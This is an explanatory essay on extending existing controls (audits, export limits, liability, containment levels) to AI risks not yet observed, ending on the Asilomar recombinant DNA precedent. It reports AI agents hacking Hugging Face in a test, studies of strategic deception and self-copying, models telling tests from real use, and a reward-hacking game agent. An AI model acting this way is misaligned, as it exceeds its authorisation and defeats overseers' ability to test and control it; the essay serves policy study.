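# Extending Existing Controls to AI Risks That Have Not Yet Occurred

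## What it means to extend a control to a risk that has not occurred

Governments and companies often respond to a feared harm from artificial intelligence (AI) by extending a rule or practice first developed for another danger. Rules and proposals for AI have borrowed from biological containment, limits on nuclear material, export licensing, product safety law and financial audit. Existing controls are appealing because they already have inspectors, case law and habits of compliance. "We are not starting from zero," said Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Lu pointed to incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, but added that those practices might not be enough as AI systems grow more capable.

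Practitioners in aviation and medicine learned much of what they know from crashes and deaths. Some of the AI harms that people now want to prevent have not happened yet, so there are no cases to study. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) nonetheless recommended oversight that covers risks nobody has yet observed in the world. It is an open question how well existing controls can cover such risks.

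*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm, and a risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. For example, bacteria growing in a cheese vat are a hazard, and the risk depends on how likely someone is to eat the cheese and how ill they would become. Some management standards use "risk" for any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good ones. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, prefer the narrower definition, which covers only harm, for advanced AI because the aim there is to protect people.

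A control is a law, standard or practice that reduces a risk. (AI researchers also use "control" to mean the ability to steer or halt a system, as in "loss of control".) An existing control was designed for a hazard that had already caused harm or that its designers understood well. Extending it means applying it, or a close copy, to a risk its designers did not have in mind. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most AI risk management standards were written before general-purpose systems existed and suit software with a single narrow task, so a company that applies one to a general-purpose model is already extending it.

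### The five parts of a control

Every control has a thing it regulates, a trigger that switches it on, a person or company responsible, an action they must take, and an authority that enforces it. In a food recall, the thing regulated is food on sale, such as a batch of soft cheese. The trigger is a laboratory result showing listeria in a sample, or a cluster of patients who ate the same brand. The manufacturer is responsible, and must pull the batch from shops and warn buyers. A food safety agency enforces this, and can order a recall or impose a fine.

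The cheese recall works because its parts suit the hazard. A laboratory can detect listeria, a batch number ties the cheese to a factory, and cheese that has been returned cannot make anyone ill. A recall would achieve little for an AI model whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that users can run and modify such a model without restriction. Even if the agency found a trigger, a responsible company and a legal power, the copies would still be on other people's computers.

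The other parts can fail too. Responsibility becomes unclear when one company builds a model, a second adapts it and a third puts it in a product. The rule can also cover far too much. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) gives the example of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1980s law under which, read literally, people could be jailed for sharing a password with a spouse.

Triggers cause the most trouble because they usually rely on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the danger a rule is meant to address. Industries with long experience can sometimes quantify the danger itself. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation standard, under which failures that prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. AI developers mostly use capability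 thresholds instead, which require extra safeguards once a model performs well enough at a dangerous task. These thresholds indicate whether harm is possible but much less about how likely it is, which also depends on who might attempt it and what other obstacles they would face.

### What AI rules attach to

Extended controls usually target frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A frontier model may be ordinary a year later, so a rule that names a fixed level of ability will eventually cover different models from the ones its drafters had in mind.

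A regulator can apply controls to a frontier model in several ways, including through its weights and its training compute. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so a company can guard them, a thief can steal them, and a government can try to keep them inside its borders. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. It is therefore used as a proxy for the model's capabilities, though how good a proxy it is remains a separate question.

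An AI agent is a system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. While a chatbot answers a question, an agent might write a program, run it, search the web and hand part of the work to other agents. This matters for regulation because an agent can do damage without a human choosing each step.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. Bengio and colleagues define deployment as making a system available to users in real-world settings, and many familiar controls start at about that point, when a product reaches customers. A control triggered by release does not apply while the model is used only inside the company, even if it is working as an agent with internet access.

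Loss of control is the most disputed of these terms. Here it means that an AI system acts outside what its operators authorised and they cannot promptly notice or stop it. Bengio and colleagues use a much narrower definition, in which systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The UN panel's definition, that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, is closer to the one used here. An incident can meet one of these definitions and fall well short of another.

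### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why societies so often regulate technology badly. To avoid a technology's harms, people must know what the harms are while they can still change the technology. Early on, change is easy but the effects are unknown, and by the time the effects are plain, change has become slow and expensive.

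*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. By the time those problems were obvious, so many other technologies depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too.

Collingridge thought better forecasting was hopeless and advised making decisions whose mistakes can be discovered quickly and undone cheaply. Croy objects that this flexibility has a cost, which is hardest to estimate exactly when the advice applies. If nobody in 1908 could foresee smog, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it. Croy argues instead that ignorance is never quite so complete. The electric car of 1990 was also a new technology, yet people could forecast its effects far better than anyone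 in 1908 could have forecast those of the car.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, refines that objection by distinguishing new technologies from new ways of doing harm. It reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that governments coped well with new technologies that did harm in familiar ways, such as a new factory process whose fumes obey known chemistry. Governments struggled much more when the way of doing harm was also new, as when chemists discovered that chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone. They also struggled with loosely defined technologies, where a single name covers many activities with different risks and rules tend to cover too much or too little. The article includes AI among these loosely defined technologies.

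But regulation was sometimes good even when knowledge was poor. Nobody could calculate every way a nuclear reactor might fail, but there were few reactors, competent organisations ran them, and engineers could add layers of protection.

The distinction between a new technology and a new way of doing harm is probably the most useful idea in this literature for anyone thinking of extending a control. An existing control is based on knowledge of how one kind of harm happens, and people who extend it assume that the new harm will happen in much the same way. That assumption seems reasonable when the fear is that AI will help someone obtain a known pathogen, because biologists understand the pathogen regardless of where the advice came from. It seems weaker for an AI agent that evades its operators, because dishonest employees and computer worms are only partial precedents and neither fits well.

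AI worsens the dilemma because it develops quickly. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) discusses the dilemma alongside the "pacing problem", the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. Extending an existing control takes less time than writing a new one. Anticipatory governance is a broader response that builds foresight, rules or institutions before anyone knows a technology's harms. *Steering AI's Future*, a paper for the OECD (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), divides it into guiding values, strategic intelligence, stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international co-operation. An extension may be part of such a programme, but a regulator can also make one without a programme by reading an old statute in a new way.

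### From argued to realised

The word "hypothetical" covers risks with different levels of evidence, though people often use it as if it had one meaning. At one end of the range, a risk has only been argued for from theory, such as the argument that a system pursuing almost any goal has reason to gather resources and resist being switched off. Researchers may then show the behaviour in a test, and after that there may be a near miss, a real event that stopped short of the feared harm. At the other end, the harm has happened. These differences matter in practice because controls are triggered by different kinds of evidence. A control triggered by test results can operate long before one that takes effect only when an injured person sues.

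CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1* uses the example of a model that might lie to explain why test results are hard to interpret. If the model lies once in a hundred tests, that is strong evidence that it can lie, but a hundred honest answers show only that it did not lie in those situations. Bengio and colleagues write that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected.

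In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded the test evidence for loss of control. They reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to it, such as strategic deception and a system's ability to copy itself. They assessed whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole property, and produced results that would carry over to the real world. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade that reflects the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the risk. Strategic deception, which had the broadest evidence, received the same grade. Self-copying received the lower grade of "speculative" because the only two studies of it had conflicting results.

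No study scored high on how well its results carry over to the real world. Uuk and colleagues suspect that no study of the most dangerous properties ever will, because a responsible researcher cannot stage a realistic version of the event. If they are right, a regulator who insists on realistic proof may not get it until the harm has occurred.

Their evidence covered systems available up to mid-2025, and events have since moved the risk along the range. According to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), agents in an OpenAI test hacked the AI platform Hugging Face between May and July 2026. The UN panel concluded that in this case a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together outside the laboratory. If the risk is defined as a break-in by AI agents at an outside company, it has now occurred,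 but if it is defined as loss of control in the strict sense of Bengio and colleagues, the incident was at most a near miss because it was stopped.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject the panel's emphasis. They see a failure of corporate oversight and criticize the panel for sidelining "tried-and-tested corporate liability". Negligence law may need little extension if the event was ordinary carelessness with a powerful tool, but punishing carelessness will not address the whole problem if, as the panel fears, the training of AI agents produces a new kind of failure.

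Other AI risks fall elsewhere on the range. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI in real cyberattacks. The risk from biological weapons is harder to place. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons, though nobody had demonstrated this danger.

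### Five tests for an extension

Five questions make it possible to compare controls as unlike as a containment laboratory and a financial audit.

1. Does the control reach the risk? The thing regulated and the person responsible have to include the source of the danger. A rule about products on sale misses a model that its developer uses only in-house.

2. Does it trigger before serious harm? A food recall can begin after the first few illnesses and still prevent most of the rest. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that environmental rules usually lag behind the damage and then catch up, which counts as success only where nature is forgiving enough to avoid sudden or irreversible collapse. A control that waits for a first disaster is a poor match for a risk whose first disaster may be the worst.

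3. Does the required action reduce the risk? Paperwork can satisfy a rule and change nothing. The same article notes that environmental impact assessment, which began as a way to inform decisions about risk in advance, has often degraded into a procedural requirement.

4. Does it stand up legally? An agency needs authority over the new subject, and a court may refuse to read an old statute as broadly as the agency does. If the court does accept the broad reading, the statute may then catch conduct that nobody meant to forbid.

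5. Is its cost bearable if the risk never comes? The bill includes compliance, delay and useful work that nobody does. Croy's complaint against Collingridge applies here: the certainty that some mistakes will happen cannot justify an expensive safeguard, because the mistakes may turn out to be rare or trivial. A cheap control that is easy to withdraw can rest on a theoretical argument, while one that halts research or closes a market needs firmer evidence.

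## Three approaches: existing law first, rules in advance, and reserve capacity

Whether a government should extend a control to a harm that has not yet occurred depends partly on how it thinks the law should treat new technology. Some writers would rely on existing law until experience exposes a gap. Others would write rules before the harm occurs. A more recent proposal is to hold off on most rules and meanwhile build up the staff, information and legal powers that a regulator might suddenly need.

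### Existing law first

*Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (Easterbrook, 1996), from a conference on the law of the internet, makes the classic argument for leaving the law alone. Easterbrook, a US federal judge, argued that lawyers should get the general law of property right and then apply it to computer networks. He compared the law of computer networks to "the law of the horse", a course that a dean of the University of Chicago's law school had been proud not to offer. Many cases involve horses, because people sell them, race them and get kicked by them, but a student who reads only the kicking cases will learn little about the law of injuries.

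He also thought lawyers knew too little to do anything more ambitious. Their predictions about technology were usually wrong, and courts had not even settled how many journal articles a researcher could photocopy. Where nobody knew the best rule, he wanted clear, tradable rights, initially assigned so that they were easy to reverse. For example, he would have given authors control over electronic distribution. An author who preferred free distribution could allow it, but one who had lost the right could regain control only over people who had signed a contract.

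That advice works better for copyright, where authors and readers can bargain their way out of a bad rule, than for catastrophes. The victims of an engineered pathogen cannot bargain with whoever released it.

Lessig, then a Harvard law professor, replied in *The Law of the Horse* (1999) that old laws rely on facts about the world that nobody thought to write into them. A ban on selling pornography to children works in a shop because the shopkeeper can see who is a child, but a website receives only a request for a page, which doesn't show the visitor's age. Lessig listed four things that constrain behaviour: law, social norms, prices and "architecture", meaning the physical world or, online, the software. If the architecture changes, a law can stop working even though its text stays the same.

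Something similar could happen with AI agents. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who "intentionally" access a computer without authorisation. Its drafters could assume that a person had decided to commit each break-in. But an agent might break in while pursuing another task, without anyone asking it to.

Chisholm, in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have* (October 2026), updates Easterbrook's position for the Foundation for Economic Education, an American free-market group. Fraud, price-fixing and discrimination in lending are illegal whether or not the offender uses AI. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada negligent over a refund policy that its chatbot had invented, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. Chisholm argues that thousands of judges hearing real disputes will learn more than a legislature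 that tries to imagine them in advance.

He adds that regulators have lopsided incentives, because there are hearings when a drug kills a patient but not when patients die because a drug was delayed. He does accept a rule made before anyone is hurt if lawmakers name the danger, show why current law falls short and fit the remedy to it.

The main objection is that courts act after the harm. The threat of damages can still make a company careful beforehand, but some dangerous conduct breaks no law. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI developer Anthropic that found thousands of software flaws unknown to the software's makers. According to the paper, releasing a similar model to the public without warning would probably have been legal and might have done serious damage. This case seems to meet Chisholm's own test for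 an exception, because the danger has been identified and current law does not cover it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also distrust sweeping new rules, though for different reasons. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* treats AI as a powerful but ordinary technology whose effects will spread only as fast as human institutions adapt. They would rely largely on each sector's regulators to counter competitive pressure to cut corners on safety. They recommend resilience against catastrophe and warn that drastic measures to stop superintelligent AI would make matters worse.

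*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) illustrates what resilience might involve with the example of a criminal who uses AI to write convincing fraudulent emails to a company's staff. The company can make staff addresses harder to find, train people to recognise the emails, and limit how many employees can open sensitive files. None of these measures requires control over the AI model, which is helpful because such control gets harder as models become cheaper. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020. Two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. The paper nonetheless presents adaptation as a complement to controls on models. Adaptation works best against harms that come in many small instances, from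 which a society can learn.

The response *AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual effects would not prove that AI belongs in the same class as earlier technologies. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

Resilience also requires more from governments than Chisholm would ask. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls it the most neglected defence against AI risks and says that institutions need serious reform. A government that accepted this argument would have a great deal to do even if it passed no rules for AI developers.

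### Rules in advance

The precautionary principle is the best-known argument for acting early. In its strictest form, it forbids an activity until its proponents have shown that it is safe. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this version gives no guidance, because there are risks on every side. Approving a new drug exposes patients to its side effects and banning it exposes them to the disease, so the strict principle forbids both. Sunstein thought people miss this contradiction because they attend to some risks and overlook others. He accepted a narrower principle for possible catastrophes whose likelihood nobody can estimate.

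Some scholars make a similar exception for extinction. If a loss is infinite, even a tiny chance of it outweighs any ordinary benefit. Winter and Bullock accept this reasoning but doubt that it helps much in deciding what to do about AI. They argue that research would continue in authoritarian states if democracies stopped, and that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so stopping and continuing could both risk an infinite loss. They object less to the European Union's version of the principle, under which regulators compare the downsides of regulating with the downsides of not regulating.

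*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave an early and influential argument for rules in advance that does not depend on infinite stakes. It argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly in frontier models, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and that models can spread quickly, for example through theft or open release. A regulator that waits for proof of danger may therefore find that the model is already in wide circulation. The paper called for rules to cover models that *could* have dangerous capabilities, while acknowledging that the models of 2023 did not yet seem to have them.

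They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and some means of enforcement, possibly including licences to develop or release a model. Governments have since adopted the milder parts. According to Winter and Bullock, the most significant AI safety laws so far mostly require companies to publish information or report it to an agency.

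In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell respond to opponents who say that a government should not legislate without evidence of harm. They value evidence, but argue that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more research to delay regulation. The paper concludes that a government that wants evidence should first pass rules that produce it, and lists fifteen goals for such rules.

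The California frontier policy report of June 2025 drew a similar lesson from the history of tobacco and energy companies that knew more about the dangers of their products than they told the public. It recommended disclosure backed by outside verification. It also argued that people can reason about harms they have not observed. For example, they can predict that a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without watching one explode. The comparison is fair but limited, because physicists could calculate the yield of a bomb and nobody has an equivalent calculation for loss of control over AI.

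The strongest objection to rules in advance is that governments are bad at forecasting technology. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) disputes that rapid technological change calls for rapid lawmaking, and argues that protecting society from hasty laws matters more than future-proofing the law. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024) examines the more practical question of whether regulators have the technical means and institutions to carry out commonly proposed rules.

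Supporters can reply that some rules need less foresight than others. To ban a particular design, a regulator has to know which designs are dangerous, but to require reporting of test results, it only has to think the results might matter. The forecasting objection is therefore strong against detailed technical requirements but much weaker against disclosure rules.

### Reserve capacity

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, build their proposal, "radical optionality," on that difference. They argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well later. They assume that AI as transformative as farming or industry could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, that its military uses mean governments will have to oversee it to some extent, and that the institutions to do so take years to build.

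Most of their recommendations are modest, such as reporting requirements, protection for employees who report dangers, government testing of models, better security for model weights and higher pay for technical staff. The burden on companies could be small. They estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump took office.

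The proposal is "radical" because Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost without limit on preparation, since even a 5% chance of improving the outcome would justify the money. They worry about lost innovation rather than expense, so they prefer measures that mainly use taxpayers' money. This reasoning is loose, because money spent on AI is not available for hospitals or pandemic defences, and the same argument would support unlimited spending on any sufficiently large risk.

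Regulators who acquire new powers may also look for reasons to use them. In a shorter article on the proposal, Bullock (2026) admits that he cannot rule out abuse. He and Winter rely on oversight by elected politicians, and they note that an agency with good information is less likely to overreact. The US Supreme Court had just ruled, on 29 June 2026, that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, and one of Bullock's readers doubted that a politicised agency could build an expert staff.

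The possibility of abuse is also why Winter and Bullock do not recommend broader emergency powers, although the worst scenarios would call for quick action. They cite a dispute in which, in their view, the US government misused such powers to punish Anthropic over a contract negotiation. Their caution is understandable, but it means a well-informed government might recognise an emergency and still lack the authority to respond.

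Timing is a more basic problem. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours transparency laws first and stricter rules once the evidence is available, but he also expects "powerful AI" within a year or two. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* argues that if he is right, governments will not have time to gather the evidence, debate it and legislate. Winter and Bullock can answer that slow institutions are a reason to start preparing now. That is true, but preparation helps only if a usable warning arrives before the harm.

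### Rules, standards and misspecification

A government that decides to act must also decide how precisely to write the law. The legal economist Louis Kaplow set out the choice in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). Lawmakers can write a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, that specifies what is forbidden before anyone acts, or they can write a standard, such as "drive safely", and leave a court to decide afterwards what it required.

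Kaplow compared rules and standards by cost. Rules cost more to write because lawmakers have to investigate the subject first. Standards cost more to use because each person has to guess what a court would say, and each court has to work it out. If a rule costs an extra *R* to write and a standard costs an extra *s* each time someone applies it, the rule becomes cheaper after *R/s* uses. Rules therefore suit conduct that is common and similar each time, while standards suit conduct that is rare or varied.

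This argument can favour rules over standards even for AI catastrophes, which would be rare, because Kaplow counted both court cases and the occasions when people consult the law to decide how to act. Developers train, test and release models often, so they may use a rule many times even if the harm never occurs. A standard also gets much of its content from judgments in earlier cases. There are no such cases for a harm that has not occurred, so a developer trying to take "reasonable care" has little guidance.

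Rules can also fail because they rely on a proxy that does not serve their purpose. Winter and Bullock call this misspecification in *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a 2024 working paper, borrowing the term from AI research. In 2016, for example, OpenAI researchers trained a system to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points instead of for winning. It learned to drive in circles collecting bonuses, even as it crashed into other boats.

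Some misspecified laws cover too little. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then built a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, so it was never technically "in orbit" and did not violate the treaty's wording. The United States had to expand its early warning system to deal with the threat the treaty was meant to remove.

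The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 failed even more completely, becoming obsolete within six years. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common in homes and wrote detailed rules for them, including royalties on each machine, but the Act's definition of a recording excluded those on computer hard drives. A court therefore held that the Act did not apply to an early MP3 player that copied music from hard drives.

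Other laws cover too much. Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars in 2011, but its definition was so broad that it included ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal the law and start again.

A proxy can also work at first and become less useful over time. In 1991 the US government restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers improved, it repeatedly raised the limit, which reached 85,000 million by 2000. By then buyers could link cheap machines together to exceed any limit, yet the government kept this kind of limit until 2006. Thresholds based on training compute could become less useful in the same way.

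Winter and Bullock suggest using fewer proxies, writing a law's purpose into its text, reviewing it regularly and letting an agency update its definitions. But agencies often treat reviews as a formality, and companies find it harder to plan around a definition that an agency can change. A vetoed California bill, SB 1047, illustrates the trade-off between flexibility and certainty. It would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, probably to reassure start-ups that it would not affect them. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run cost under $6 million. A more flexible definition in an earlier draft would have handled DeepSeek better but given start-ups less reassurance.

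Misspecification is a particular danger when a government extends an existing control, because the control's proxies, such as a quantity of plutonium or a list of pathogens, were meant for a different hazard.

### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers helps show where the three approaches disagree. Suppose a state faces a risk that may or may not be real. If the risk is real and the state has done nothing new, it loses 90. Preparing costs 1 and cuts the loss to 40. Regulating now costs 8 and cuts the loss to 20. The state pays these costs even if the risk is not real.

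If *p* is the probability that the risk is real, the expected costs are:

- doing nothing new: 90*p*
- preparing: 1 + 40*p*
- regulating now: 8 + 20*p*

Doing nothing and preparing cost the same when 90*p* = 1 + 40*p*, which gives a probability of 2%. Preparing and regulating cost the same when 1 + 40*p* = 8 + 20*p*, which gives 35%. So the state should do nothing below 2%, prepare between 2% and 35%, and regulate above that.

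Now suppose the warning comes so late that preparing cuts the loss only to 85. Preparing then costs 1 + 85*p*, which beats doing nothing only when the probability is above 20%. Regulating already beats doing nothing from about 11%, so preparing is never the best choice.

| Probability that the risk is real | Do nothing new | Prepare, early warning | Prepare, late warning | Regulate now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
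| 1% | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.85 | 8.2 |
| 10% | 9 | 5 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 50% | 45 | 21 | 43.5 | 18 |

*Expected cost of each choice; all figures are invented.*

Because preparation costs so little in this example, it remains the best choice at some probabilities even if it cuts the loss by only about a tenth, to 81. The case for regulating is sensitive to the quality of the rule. If a misspecified rule still cost 8 but cut the loss only to 60, preparing with an early warning would be better than regulating at every probability.

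People who agree on the probability of a disaster can therefore disagree about policy because they expect different amounts of warning or have different opinions of the people who would write the rules. Chisholm could also dispute the starting figure of 90, since existing liability law gives companies a reason to be careful. A real government can also mix the options. For example, a reporting requirement is light regulation that also serves as preparation.

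### How arguments from analogy go wrong

All three camps argue from history, and they tend to choose examples that suit them. Chisholm says that printing, photography, cars and aeroplanes each set off a panic that later faded. He leaves out asbestos and leaded petrol, about which people may have worried too little. Casper and colleagues chose tobacco and fossil fuels, industries notorious for concealing what they knew. Neither list is a fair sample of new technologies, so neither can show how often early alarm is justified.

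Comparisons with nuclear technology can support either side. Winter and Bullock observe that overregulation of nuclear power probably led to hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people kept burning dirtier fuels. Yet hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. Deciding whether AI is more like nuclear power or nuclear weapons largely settles the argument. Winter and Bullock's own evidence against anticipatory rules is also open to more than one reading. They contrast the early internet, where American restraint worked well, with the Audio Home Recording Act, where foresight failed. The California report instead treats the early internet as a warning that design choices made with too little attention to security can be very hard to undo.

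Analogies can also conflict. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes an "analogy trap" in which policymakers treat AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure and end up with overlapping and often contradictory rules. A single model can plausibly be all three, so choosing the closest analogy will not remove the conflict.

A different mistake is to copy the form of a control without the conditions that made it work, as an AI licence modelled on drug approval would. Drug regulators can rely on trials because a few thousand patients resemble the millions who will take the drug later, and because a drug works the same way in a trial as outside it. An AI model might behave differently when it detects a test, so a regulator could reproduce the whole approval process and learn much less from it.

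*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that practices transfer unevenly. It scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The companies scored between 8% and 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 75% for governance (such as who makes decisions and who checks them), but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk.

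One interpretation, which the study itself suggests, is that companies can take governance practices from other industries but still have to invent much of the risk analysis. For example, a company can appoint a risk officer on the aviation model straight away, but it cannot use aviation's failure rates to analyze its own risks. Missing science does not explain all the low scores, since seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, a practice they could have copied. The study measured what companies had put in writing, which may differ from what they do.

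People forget failed precedents more easily than successful ones. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, draws lessons from both the successes and the failures of past technology governance, but a campaigner for a new rule has little reason to mention the failures. Anyone who proposes to limit AI by computing power should have to explain why the supercomputer limits of the 1990s stopped working. Legislatures also repeal failed laws, so someone looking for models among the driverless-car laws now in force would not find Nevada's first attempt.

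## Laboratory containment levels, from recombinant DNA to AI

In the mid-1970s, molecular biologists applied laboratory practices developed for known germs to bacteria carrying genes from other species, which might prove harmless or might spread cancer. This is the fullest completed example of extending a control to a risk that had not occurred. Within about a decade, scientists wrote the rules, tested one of the main fears behind them and relaxed most of the rules. In 2023, Anthropic borrowed the idea of graded containment for its AI models. This has gone less smoothly, partly because testing for a feared AI capability is harder than testing a feared microbe.

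### The pause of 1974

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms, a technique first reported in 1972. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had joined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some rodents, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. According to Invention & Technology's *The Dna Dilemma*, Berg proposed to copy the hybrid inside *Escherichia coli*, a common laboratory bacterium, and Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory led other biologists in objecting. *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, so escaped bacteria might have carried tumour-virus genes into people.

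Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the possible hazards of recombinant DNA. Berg, who chaired the resulting committee, published its answer with Baltimore and other colleagues as a letter in *Science* in July 1974. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* asked researchers everywhere to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. For experiments with ordinary animal DNA, the letter advised caution but no pause.

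The eleven signatories wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that the pause might prevent some worthwhile research. It would last until somebody had evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. The signatories asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to oversee hazard experiments and write guidelines. They also called for an international meeting early the next year.

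### Matching containment to a guess

That meeting took place on 24–27 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, according to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. The participants agreed that most of the work should go ahead behind suitable barriers. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* set out four levels of containment and the experiments that belonged in each. The lowest level copied the routine of hospital microbiology laboratories, and the highest used facilities designed for highly infectious agents.

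| Level | Main precautions | Example of work at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | No eating or smoking; laboratory coats; prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth; restricted access; safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Most DNA from cold-blooded animals |
| Moderate | Gloves; air pressure below that outside; weakened host bacteria | DNA from animal viruses, mammals and birds |
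| High | Airlocks; showers on leaving; treatment of exhaust air and waste | The riskiest work that makes a species more able to cause disease |
| Deferred | No existing facility was good enough | Toxin genes; DNA from highly dangerous pathogens |

*Containment levels agreed at Asilomar, simplified.*

The participants sorted these organisms by how closely the source of their DNA was related to humans. Hardly any of the organisms existed yet, so nobody could sort them by the diseases they caused. DNA from a mammal seemed more likely than DNA from a frog to contain a hidden virus that could infect people, so it went into a stricter laboratory. A researcher who had established exactly what a piece of mammalian DNA contained could move it to a lower containment level.

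The participants trusted what they called biological barriers even more. A researcher could use host bacteria too delicate to survive outside the laboratory, and carry the new DNA on molecules unable to pass into other hosts. Such barriers still work when somebody drops a flask. The participants thought they could make the research safer by many orders of magnitude, but insisted that researchers rigorously test the weakened strains before relying on them.

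They acknowledged that little was known about how long laboratory bacteria survived in the wild, and even less about whether added DNA would help or hinder them. They described their assignments as interim, asked for yearly reassessment and gave high priority to research that would fill these gaps.

NIH turned the scheme into guidelines in June 1976, after a public meeting that February with scientists and advisers on law, ethics and the environment. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, which broadly followed the Asilomar levels, and three levels of biological containment for work in *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain that survives poorly in the human gut. EK1 meant the ordinary strain. EK2 meant a weakened version, of which no more than about one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. EK3 meant a weakened version whose poor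 survival researchers had confirmed in animals and people.

Before starting an experiment, a researcher looked up the source of the DNA to find the required pair of containment levels, one for the room and one for the microbe. Random fragments of primate DNA, for example, needed either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3, so a weaker microbe could compensate for a less secure room.

The guidelines were mandatory only for scientists who took NIH money. Many private companies voluntarily submitted their work for approval, and some states and towns made their own rules.

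### Testing the fear

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, two NIH virologists, designed experiments to test whether bacteria or their viruses could spread a tumour virus. They used polyoma, which infects mice easily but is not known to harm people. This let them simulate the feared accident using mice in place of laboratory workers, and they worked in a P4 facility in case the experiments proved dangerous.

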